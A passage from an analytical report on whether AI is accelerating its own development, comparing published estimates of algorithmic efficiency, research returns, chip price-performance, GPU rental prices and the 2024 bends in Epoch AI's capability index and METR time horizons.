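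Access to a company's private data does not remove the problem either. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. It would help if each side named in advance a result that would change its mind. For example, if someone thinks AI can never do more than 80% of a researcher's work, they must also think uplift cannot exceed 5, so a reliable measurement of 10 would prove them wrong.

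## What algorithmic efficiency data show

Algorithmic efficiency should be the first published trend to accelerate if AI is speeding up research. No published estimate shows that its doubling time has shortened since 2025. This is only weak evidence against self-acceleration, because most of the data end too early and the rest are too noisy.

### How researchers estimate it

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick a score and find the least training compute that models of each date needed to reach it. If that amount halves in eight months, efficiency has doubled. But few models land close to any one score, and a trend through two of them can be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At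 that pace, efficiency would grow 244 million-fold in a year.

Ho and colleagues used a regression, which can include models with many different scores. They assumed that a model's capability equals k × ln(training compute) + b, where k measures how much capability extra compute adds and b measures the quality of the model's algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in a family share algorithms and data and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so each year developers needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

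The weak point in the estimate is k, which measures how much capability rises with compute. A lower k means that software has to account for more of the progress. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20 times a year. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. The intervals for the three families run from 1 time a year, meaning no progress, to 50 times a year.

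Both methods rely on existing models built by companies, and the companies with the best algorithms often have the most compute too. Experiments can separate the effects of algorithms and compute. In an ablation, researchers remove one innovation from a modern model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same result. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this with small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Most innovations individually gave less than a twofold gain in efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a modern model is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the actual figure was 7.9, so combining ablations this way exaggerates progress.

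### Estimates from 1.6 to 20 times a year

For some time the standard figure came from a 2024 study of several hundred language models, which Ho also led. It found that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3 times a year, doubling roughly every eight months. The 95% interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The study assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

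Later estimates fall on both sides of that figure. An Epoch AI article lists one by Aaron Scher, who tracked the compute needed to reach fixed levels of capability and estimated a 20-fold efficiency gain a year. In the same article, Ho guesses that the gain is 10-fold a year when all training is included, though he adds that his number might change from day to day.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured a gain in algorithmic efficiency of 1.57 times a year, which is at the low end of the estimates. Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them.

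Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is mainly about inference, the running of a finished model. Its main input is the fall in price of open models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after subtracting improvements in hardware. This gives an efficiency gain of 3.2 times a year, which drops to 2.5 when pooled with three estimates from training.

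| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year (interval) | Doubling time in months (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study led by Ho | Main training phase | 3 (1.5–64) | 7.6 (2.0–21) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly the main phase | 6 (1–50) | 4.6 (2.1 to no improvement) |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly the main phase | 20 (2–200) | 2.8 (1.6–12) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 11 |
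| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | 18 (17–21) |
| Ho's guess, 2026 | All training | 10 (2–50) | 3.6 (2.1–12) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Inference, pooled with training | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 9.0 (4.1–20) |

The intervals are of different kinds. Scher's and Ho's guesses have 80% ranges, and Patel and Han's error bars show one standard deviation.

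Publications therefore use very different figures for how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60 times. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, or a little over 6 times a year, to work out how fast an intelligence explosion would begin.

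### Why they disagree

Ho is suspicious of the high estimates, including his own. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's software about a million times as efficient. Yet the two designs aren't very different. Epoch AI offers two explanations, and both matter for detecting AI's contribution.

First, some innovations improve efficiency more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their experiments to the compute budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study. Two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale: the move from the LSTM to the transformer, and a correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. With a very small compute budget, the whole decade of progress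 may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved over the same time.

This makes the growth rate depend on the starting point. Suppose developers keep using one modern design and only train it with more compute each year. Their efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the advantage over the transformer is a constant factor of two. The 63% figure is based on compute growing 4.1-fold a year. If companies raised that to 8-fold without inventing anything, measured efficiency would grow about 105% a year, and its line on a logarithmic chart would be 47% steeper.

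The second explanation is better data. In Patel and Han's experiment, improvements in training text from 2019 to 2025 gave a 12-fold gain, and improvements in model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying them. Most of the data gains came from better filtering of web text. AI agents could do this kind of work by trial and error, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out to Patel and Han, so automation might speed it up a lot. But careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text, and the gains from sorting the same web pages more carefully are limited.

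It is hard to say which explanation matters more at the frontier. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, while the largest training runs now probably exceed 10^26. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to get their LSTM results. Ho leans towards data as the explanation for recent progress, because models improved over the previous year without the growth in training compute that scale-dependent innovations would have needed.

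### What counts as training compute

The usual definition of efficiency assumes that each model has one figure for training compute and one for capability. This was a decent approximation for GPT-3 but is a poor one for current models.

Reinforcement learning is the most obvious source of gains that can be mistaken for algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. For 18 months, the company's gains came from training it did after the main phase. An analyst who counted only the main phase would see capability rise at constant compute and attribute the whole rise to efficiency. Some of it did come from efficiency, but some came from using more compute for reinforcement learning. Companies publish too little about that compute for anyone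 to separate the two.

Synthetic data causes a similar error. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. The 3% figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, though the small model could not exist without it. Distillation also does little to advance frontier capabilities, because someone has to train the better model first.

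Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the early ones gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from about 10 times the training compute. But each answer takes much more compute, so part of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to use. The amount of training needed to reach a given score now depends on how long the model is allowed to think.

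Developers also shift compute in the other direction, from running a model to training it. They often train a smaller model on far more text than the cheapest training run for the same capability would use, up to 100 times as much by Patel and Han's account, because a smaller model costs less to run. By the usual definition this looks like a loss of efficiency, even though it saves the company money.

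*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that inference efficiency has grown about as fast as training efficiency, though over a shorter period. The similarity is partly a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that they measure different things. The third is for inference, where distillation explains most of the gain.

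To remain comparable from year to year, a series would have to count the computing used in the main training phase, reinforcement learning and any teacher models, and fix the amount allowed per answer. Nobody outside the companies has these figures.

### Whether the doubling time has shortened since 2025

The best-known estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains rose from 3 times a year in 2024 to 6 in 2025 and 10 in 2026, but they come from different methods and cover different things, so the rise may not mean that progress has sped up. On a logarithmic plot, the 2026 estimate is 2.1 times as steep as the 2024 one. However, Ho's estimate of 10 includes gains made after the main training phase, which the 2024 study deliberately left out.

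Comparing the two periods properly requires applying one method to both, and most of the series can't be used this way. The 2024 study and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stop in 2023. The 700-fold gain for GPT-2 that Cunningham and colleagues report extends into the later period, but it is a single total over seven years, so it can't show whether progress was faster in the last two.

Ho and colleagues fitted a constant rate to data up to late 2025. If the slope had doubled, a gain of 6 times a year would have become 36 times, which is still inside their range of 1 to 50. That range slightly understates the method's ability to detect a change, because most of the uncertainty comes from k, and much of it would drop out of a comparison between two periods if k stayed the same. The uncertainty in how fast b rises would remain. With the first Llama family, b rises by 0.30 a year, with a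 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.48. Given two separate estimates that precise, one for each side of 2025, a standard test would detect a doubling about 64% of the time. The real chance is lower because the second period is much shorter than the first and has fewer reliable compute figures.

Patel and Han's method has by far the narrowest error bars, and researchers could repeat it every year. Their estimate of the total gain over six years has an error of about 0.3 on a natural logarithmic scale. If a comparison between recipes one year apart had the same error, a doubled slope would differ from the current trend by only 1.5 standard deviations after one year, and by 3 after two. So this approach could probably detect a doubling by about 2027, but only in published methods. If AI is helping Anthropic or OpenAI find better algorithms, those algorithms are the least likely to appear in a public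 recipe.

For inference, the uncertainty interval around the pooled estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also includes twice the estimated slope. The estimate is 0.92 on a natural logarithmic scale, so a doubling would bring it to 1.84, and the interval extends to 2.02. The estimate is based on price data that cover few models and a short period.

Ho has the impression that software progress may have sped up in recent years. He connects this with the rise of post-training, which began before coding agents could have helped much.

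### How much efficiency a unit of research buys

Research productivity, the efficiency gained per unit of research input, corrects for growth in staff and experiments. It normally falls as ideas get harder to find, so a sustained rise would be much better evidence that AI is helping than a steeper efficiency trend would be.

The published figures are long-run averages of r, which here means the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If both have grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, with both rates measured in doublings per year.

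The best data come from chess. Developers of the open-source program Stockfish test every proposed change and measure how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converted those gains in strength into equivalent gains in computing time and used the number of tests as the research input. It found an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. An r below 1 means that research of this kind would slow down if AI did all of it on a fixed stock of chips, but this estimate is only a little more than one standard error below 1.

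Epoch AI also estimated r for four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (a way of finding the best plan under constraints) and programs that solve logic puzzles called SAT problems. For each field, it had only one average growth rate for efficiency, and it used the number of people publishing relevant papers as the input. The median r was above 1 in all four, but none of the results was statistically significant. For comparison, estimates for the whole US economy are around 0.25 to 0.32.

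Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added language models, again with published papers as the input.

| Domain | Data on efficiency and research input | r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Gain from each update; number of tests | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | Average growth; number of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
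| Language models | Average growth; number of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Several fields of AI | Doubling times; growth of inputs | – | 1–4 | Forethought |
| Inference, pooled with training | Compute for a fixed result; company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |

The number of papers on language is a poor measure of the effort behind language models because it leaves out ideas from other fields, such as computer vision, which contributed a way of connecting layers. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's own inputs. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Weighting compute at two thirds gives growth in research input of about 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency growing 3-fold a year, r is 0.96. However, this measure leaves out academic research that OpenAI used.

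The value of r depends heavily on the efficiency estimate used. With the same inputs, Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57 times a year would give an r of 0.39, and Ho's guess of 10 would give 2.0. All three figures assume that experiment compute grows along with labour. If compute stays fixed and has a weight of two thirds, only a third of the return remains, and the highest figure falls to 0.67.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models whether AI labour could replace human labour, leaving out experiment compute. In the model, software progress can sustain its own acceleration only if two returns are above 1, one for efficiency and one for the share of research tasks that AI can do. With central estimates for the inputs, the second return is 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Software progress sustained its own acceleration in 49% of 200,000 simulations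 that drew each input from its plausible range. It did so in 0% of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

If efficiency grew partly because companies trained larger models, then research contributed less to the growth, and the estimates of r are too high. Epoch AI notes that correcting the old estimate of efficiency growth from 3 times a year to 10 would raise r several-fold, while accounting for scale would lower it by an unknown amount. Ho now thinks a software explosion is less likely, mostly because of the correction for scale.

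Each of these values of r is one average divided by another, so none of them can show whether AI has started to help. Showing that would take yearly figures from inside companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask above all for three measurements: the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending between people, data and different uses of compute, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. The last would be especially useful because extra spending does not automatically raise it.

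### Software research as part of a network

AI progress could still accelerate if r for software is below 1, because AI can improve more than software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) apply the growth equation to several research sectors. The sectors form a feedback loop in which progress in one makes the others more productive. A second loop runs through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

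A made-up example with two sectors shows why the links matter. Suppose that 1% better software raises monthly software progress by 0.8% and monthly chip progress by 0.4%, while 1% better chips raise chip progress by 0.5% and software progress by 0.4%. Without the links, growth would slow in both sectors, because a 1% improvement in a sector must raise that sector's own progress by at least 1% to keep its growth rate constant. With the links, growth accelerates because the sectors' combined strength is about 1.08, which is above 1. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the combined strength is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these four numbers. If the links were 0.3% instead of 0.4%, it would be just under 1 and growth would slow.

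Davidson and colleagues calibrated the paper's simulation to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, the point where the equations give infinite growth. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't change this result, provided automation spreads quickly enough.

That finding is about what would follow from full automation, so it cannot show that the loop has already sped anything up. It also relies on the same trends for its rate of software progress, and estimates of those trends range from 1.6 to 20 times a year. Part of the acceleration comes from higher output paying for research, which this report counts as investment. The links between sectors are the part that data could test, and the link between software and chips is the most important one for AI.

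## What hardware data show

Of the main hardware trends, only the price-performance of AI chips has clearly sped up in recent years. It began to improve faster in mid-2024, as Nvidia's Blackwell generation arrived. Blackwell chips were on sale before Anthropic released Claude Code, so coding agents did not design them. AI has since made measurable contributions to chips and to the code that runs on them, but the gains whose sizes have been published are far too small to change any of these trends.

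### Current growth rates

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026.

| Measure | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time | Visible break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.49-fold (1.36–1.66) | 1.7 years | Faster from mid-2024 |
| Energy efficiency of leading chips | 1.4-fold | 2 years | None clear |
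| Total computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3-fold (2.7–4.1) | 7 months | Slower recently |
| Computing power sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Slower than in 2023 |
| Largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months | None |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold (4–6) | 5.2 months | None |

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, after inflation. Price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. Two older Epoch AI analyses found long-run growth rates below the 49% a year from this measure, at 30% for leading chips and about 39% for machine-learning chips. Both compared chip models instead of averaging over everything sold, so the higher 49% figure is not evidence of a speed-up.

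Estimates of how quickly energy efficiency improves also differ. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, while an earlier Epoch AI analysis gave three. The two analyses cover different chips, so the difference is not evidence that the trend changed.

Growth in the supply of computing power has slowed. Quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold over 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Total capacity follows new sales with a delay, and it grew 2.6-fold in the latest year covered by Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

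Training compute shows no break in trend, but a recent one would be easy to miss because companies have disclosed little about their models since 2024. The largest known training run in a summary by Epoch AI is still Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

### Better chips, more chips and better use of chips

A company can get more computing by using better chips, buying more of them, or running the ones it has more efficiently. AI could contribute technically to better chips and more efficient use. A larger chip order shows only that there was money to pay for it, even when that money came from selling AI.

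Buying more chips accounts for a large part of the growth in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the biggest installations grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6-fold. Epoch AI's sales data allow a similar calculation for the whole market. Between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, spending on chips rose 1.56-fold and price-performance 1.81-fold, so buyers got about 2.8 times as much computing power. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounted for 43% of that increase.

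Spending matters even more for the largest training runs. Their cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and a few companies have taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Better price-performance accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. If AI doubled the slope of the price-performance trend and spending kept growing at the same rate, the training compute trend would become about 25% steeper.

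None of the series in the table measures how well companies use their chips, because all the chip figures rely on manufacturers' quoted peak speeds. Real workloads fall well short of those speeds. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of chip performance to 111 test runs of one language model. The chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, although the memory figure also includes time lost to communication between chips.

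These percentages cap the gains from better low-level code. If AI raised the arithmetic figure from 65% to 90% in one year, work limited by arithmetic would run 1.38 times as fast. Useful capacity would then grow about 27% faster than usual on a logarithmic scale, but only for that year. Memory-limited work, which includes much of what coding agents do, has more room to improve. Repeating the same tests on the same chips with each year's software would measure this gain directly.

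### What AI has measurably contributed

The best-documented contributions come from AlphaEvolve, a system in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to code and automated tests score the results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made one important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

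The next table converts these gains into days of ordinary growth. For the attention kernel, widely used code that lets a model relate different parts of a text, the calculation assumes that attention takes a fifth of running time.

| Contribution | Direct gain | Effect on the whole system | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini training kernel | 23% faster | 1% less training time | 2 days of training compute |
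| Data centre scheduling | – | 0.7% of computing recovered | 2 days of total capacity |
| Attention kernel | Up to 32.5% faster | About 5% more output | 11 days of training compute |

If Google repeated its combined 1.7% gain from training and scheduling every year, capacity that was growing 3.3-fold a year would grow 3.36-fold instead, a difference too small to see in the data.

Research on kernels reports much larger speed-ups, but mostly over code that nobody had tuned. *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports an average speed-up of 22-fold on a standard set of tasks, measured against PyTorch, a common programming framework, in its ordinary unoptimised mode. A few extreme cases inflate that average. The geometric mean, which they affect much less, is 2.7-fold, and only 39% of the tasks became at least twice as fast.

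Production code is a harder test. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) took 30 operations from records of real AI services and compared the speed of agents' kernels with the fastest the hardware allows. Six leading coding agents reached at most about 10% of that limit. In a case study, a specialised agent given reference kernels and expert notes matched or beat hand-tuned code. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *MaxKernel* that Google's kernel-writing agents have also matched experts on the company's TPU chips.

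An AI system that only matches experts at optimising kernels can speed up the many kernels that no expert has had time to tune, but not those that experts have already tuned. It also makes new chips useful sooner. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cuts the work of optimising a kernel from weeks to days. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Smaller companies with less carefully tuned code may therefore gain much more than Google did, but they don't set the frontier trends.

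AI's contribution to the chips themselves is harder to measure. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google then built into a new TPU, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for how much this improved the finished chip. By May 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design. The system also took two days to find better rules for managing a chip's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Another Google system, AlphaChip, has helped arrange the components on several generations of TPU.

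If AI made each two-year generation of chips deliver 10% more performance per dollar than it otherwise would, the price-performance trend would become 12% steeper and the training compute trend 3% steeper. Chip makers have used automated design software for decades, so AI would steepen the trend only if it improved chips by more than those older tools kept doing.

### Why hardware trends move in steps

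Price-performance rises mainly when buyers switch to a new generation of chips. The GB200, the first main chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, delivers about 1.8 times as much computing per dollar as the H100, Nvidia's most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The GB300, which succeeded the GB200, delivers about 2.3 times as much as the H100. As Blackwell took over, average computing per dollar across all chips sold rose by about 25%, 24%, 22%, 16% and 2% in successive quarters, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. This is the pattern of a one-off gain, but an analyst who saw only the first four quarters could easily have mistaken it for a lasting change in the trend.

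Prices can also move the series when no chip has improved. Nvidia's prices include a high profit margin, but Epoch AI values Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. At these prices, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If a tenth of all spending at the end of 2025 had moved from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, average computing per dollar would have been 15% higher, equal to about four months of normal progress.

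Trade rules had a similar but smaller effect. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export controls, accounted for about a tenth of spending in late 2024. A year later it had disappeared from the sales data, which by itself raised the average by about 9%.

Changes in number format also cause steps in the data. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second if each number takes up half as many bits, so raw speed seems to double when developers adopt a shorter format. Past formats took three to four years to spread widely. In its price-performance series, Epoch AI corrects for differences in format by multiplying speed by the number of bits in each number. It instead measures total capacity in 8-bit operations, since developers now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and running models.

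Counting operations can overstate or understate improvements in hardware. The GB300 does 50% more 4-bit operations per second than the GB200 but reads its memory no faster, so some workloads speed up by much less than 50%. When Epoch AI accounted for memory and communication between chips, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. The trend in either measure alone could change just because designers changed what they were trying to improve.

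Because each chip generation adds only one informative data point, an analyst needs several generations to establish that the trend has become faster. In Epoch AI's data, the H100 offered 1.27 times as much computing per dollar as its predecessor, and the GB200 offered 1.9 times as much as the H100. These gains imply a scatter of about 0.3 on a natural logarithmic scale, though two gains are too few for a reliable estimate. The table uses that scatter, assumes a new generation every two years, and treats the old trend of 49% a year as known exactly.

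| Slope ratio | Gain per generation | Generations needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 2.2-fold | – |
| 1.2 | 2.6-fold | 28 |
| 1.5 | 3.3-fold | 5 |
| 2 | 4.9-fold | 2 |

Nvidia has been releasing chips more often, but each release brings a smaller gain, so detecting a change in the trend would probably take about as many years as before. If the first chips designed with serious help from coding agents arrive in 2028, after the usual three years of development, a doubling of the slope in price-performance could be detectable in about 2030. A 1.5-fold increase would not be detectable until about 2036. The absence of a bend today is therefore almost no evidence about how useful AI is to chip designers.

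### Chip rents as an indirect sign

Rental prices react much faster. Todd argues that the rent for a chip should move towards the value of the work AI can do on it. He estimates that an H100, which rents for about $2 an hour, can run roughly ten GPT-5-level AI workers. If AI could do the whole job of a remote office worker, companies might bid the rent up towards a typical office wage of about $50 an hour.

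Rents for AI chips used to fall about 30% a year as newer chips came out. In spring 2026 Todd reported that they had risen 30% in four months, which left them about 46% above the old trend. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that prices for one-year H100 contracts had risen 40% and linked the rise to demand for Claude Code and open models.

Other indices show a smaller rise. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that the index from the data company Silicon Data fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. That is a rate of 29% a year, almost exactly Todd's long-run rate. By late May 2026 the index had risen to $2.64. A rival index jumped to about $3.20 and then dropped to $2.63, according to the *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* guide. So the sharp spike was probably specific to certain contracts or sellers, but the break from the old trend was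 real. If rents had kept falling 30% a year after June 2025, the Silicon Data index would have been about $1.70 in May 2026. The actual figure was 55% higher.

Rents do not seem to have collapsed since. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a seller's guide updated in November, puts most hourly prices between $2 and $7 and cites a market median of about $3.39. That median covers a different mix of sellers and contracts from the indices, so comparing it with them would not show whether rents rose over the summer.

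Shortages could have caused the rise without any increase in what AI can do. Memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, limited the production of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) reports that chip makers passed higher memory costs on to buyers between October 2025 and March 2026, and that waiting times for some Blackwell chips reached three to seven months. Power is a slower constraint, since a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

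Rapidly rising demand is the more likely main cause of the higher rents, with shortages preventing supply from catching up. Sales of computing power kept growing at roughly 2.5-fold a year. If supply had shrunk while demand stayed the same, rents would still have risen, but sales would have fallen. More expensive memory also does not raise the cost of running an H100 that is already in a data centre, although it makes a replacement more expensive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) has been growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold.

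Differences in rental price between chips support the same conclusion, but less clearly. The premium for renting a B200, a Blackwell chip, over an older H200 had shrunk to $0.28 an hour by November 2025. After new coding models came out in February 2026, it rose to $1.80, according to Tunguz, an investor. Demand from agents could explain the rise, since they use a lot of memory and the B200 has more of it, but the B200 was also in shorter supply.

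Even if demand explains the whole rise in rents, the rise is weak evidence of self-acceleration. Rents would go up just as much if AI were useful only for customer service, or if AI companies had raised a lot of money and spent it on training. The amount of computing that AI companies use to run agents for their own researchers would be more informative. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month, but this doesn't measure how much faster their research goes. When demand for agents pushes up rents, it also makes experiments more expensive, which slows some of the research the agents are meant to speed up.

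## The acceleration of 2024 in Epoch's index and METR's time horizons

The best-documented acceleration in AI so far is in capability scores. In 2024 the top score on Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast, and METR's time horizons also started to lengthen faster. Both changes came before coding agents, so something else probably caused them. It is less clear whether the progress of public models has sped up again since.

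### What a point and a doubling mean

Both measures use an item response model, a statistical tool for comparing people who took different tests. It gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

probability = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, which is 50% when ability matches difficulty.

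The ECI applies this formula to whole benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 145 would score 50%, a model at 155 would score 73%, and a model at 165 would score 88%. The fit estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models connect their benchmarks.

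Only differences in ability affect the formula, so the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is one twentieth of the gap between them. Different anchors would change the number of points gained per year but not the slope ratio.

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It replaces the estimated difficulty with the time a task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's model as:

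ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

In this equation, p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted to each model's results. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 4.2, β is 0.7 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes. The same model would complete about a third of tasks that take a person 128 minutes, and its horizon at an 80% success rate would be 16 minutes. Doubling the horizon raises α/β by 1, so if each doubling of human time counts as one unit of difficulty, each doubling of the horizon is one unit of ability.

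The human times come from software engineers, who typically made about four attempts at each of METR's 228 tasks. METR averages the successful attempts, but for 29% of the tasks it had to use an expert's estimate instead. METR calculates time horizons without using release dates, so it found their exponential growth rather than assuming it.

The method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, and the data contradict this. When Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship vary, difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

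*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends the criticism to every measure of AI capability. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody has shown that a one-point rise on the ECI is the same amount of improvement at 130 as at 160. An uneven scale could therefore make steady improvement look like acceleration.

### The bends of April and October 2024

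Epoch AI first reported that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points per year before April 2024 and 15 points per year afterwards, or about 1.9 times as fast. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The earlier slope is less certain than the later one because few strong models existed before 2024 and their scores are imprecise. In a later version of the index, GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of 121 to 130, a range equal to more than a year of progress at the earlier rate.

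The October date is also uncertain, because Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings are easier below 30 minutes. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour. Most of the doublings between them were below 30 minutes. On a scale of true difficulty, the gains of late 2024 would look smaller relative to those of 2025, and the bend in the trend would probably come later. The ECI's April date doesn't have this problem, because the index doesn't rely on how long tasks take humans.

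### Eight curves, judged by their predictions

Epoch AI tested the acceleration much more thoroughly in April 2026, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML. It prepared the data for each measure in four ways. One version included only models that set a record, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were daily series, one that carried the latest record forward and one that interpolated linearly between records.

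Epoch AI fitted eight curves to every version. They included a single straight line, a line with at most one bend, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five, which steepened smoothly, were a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

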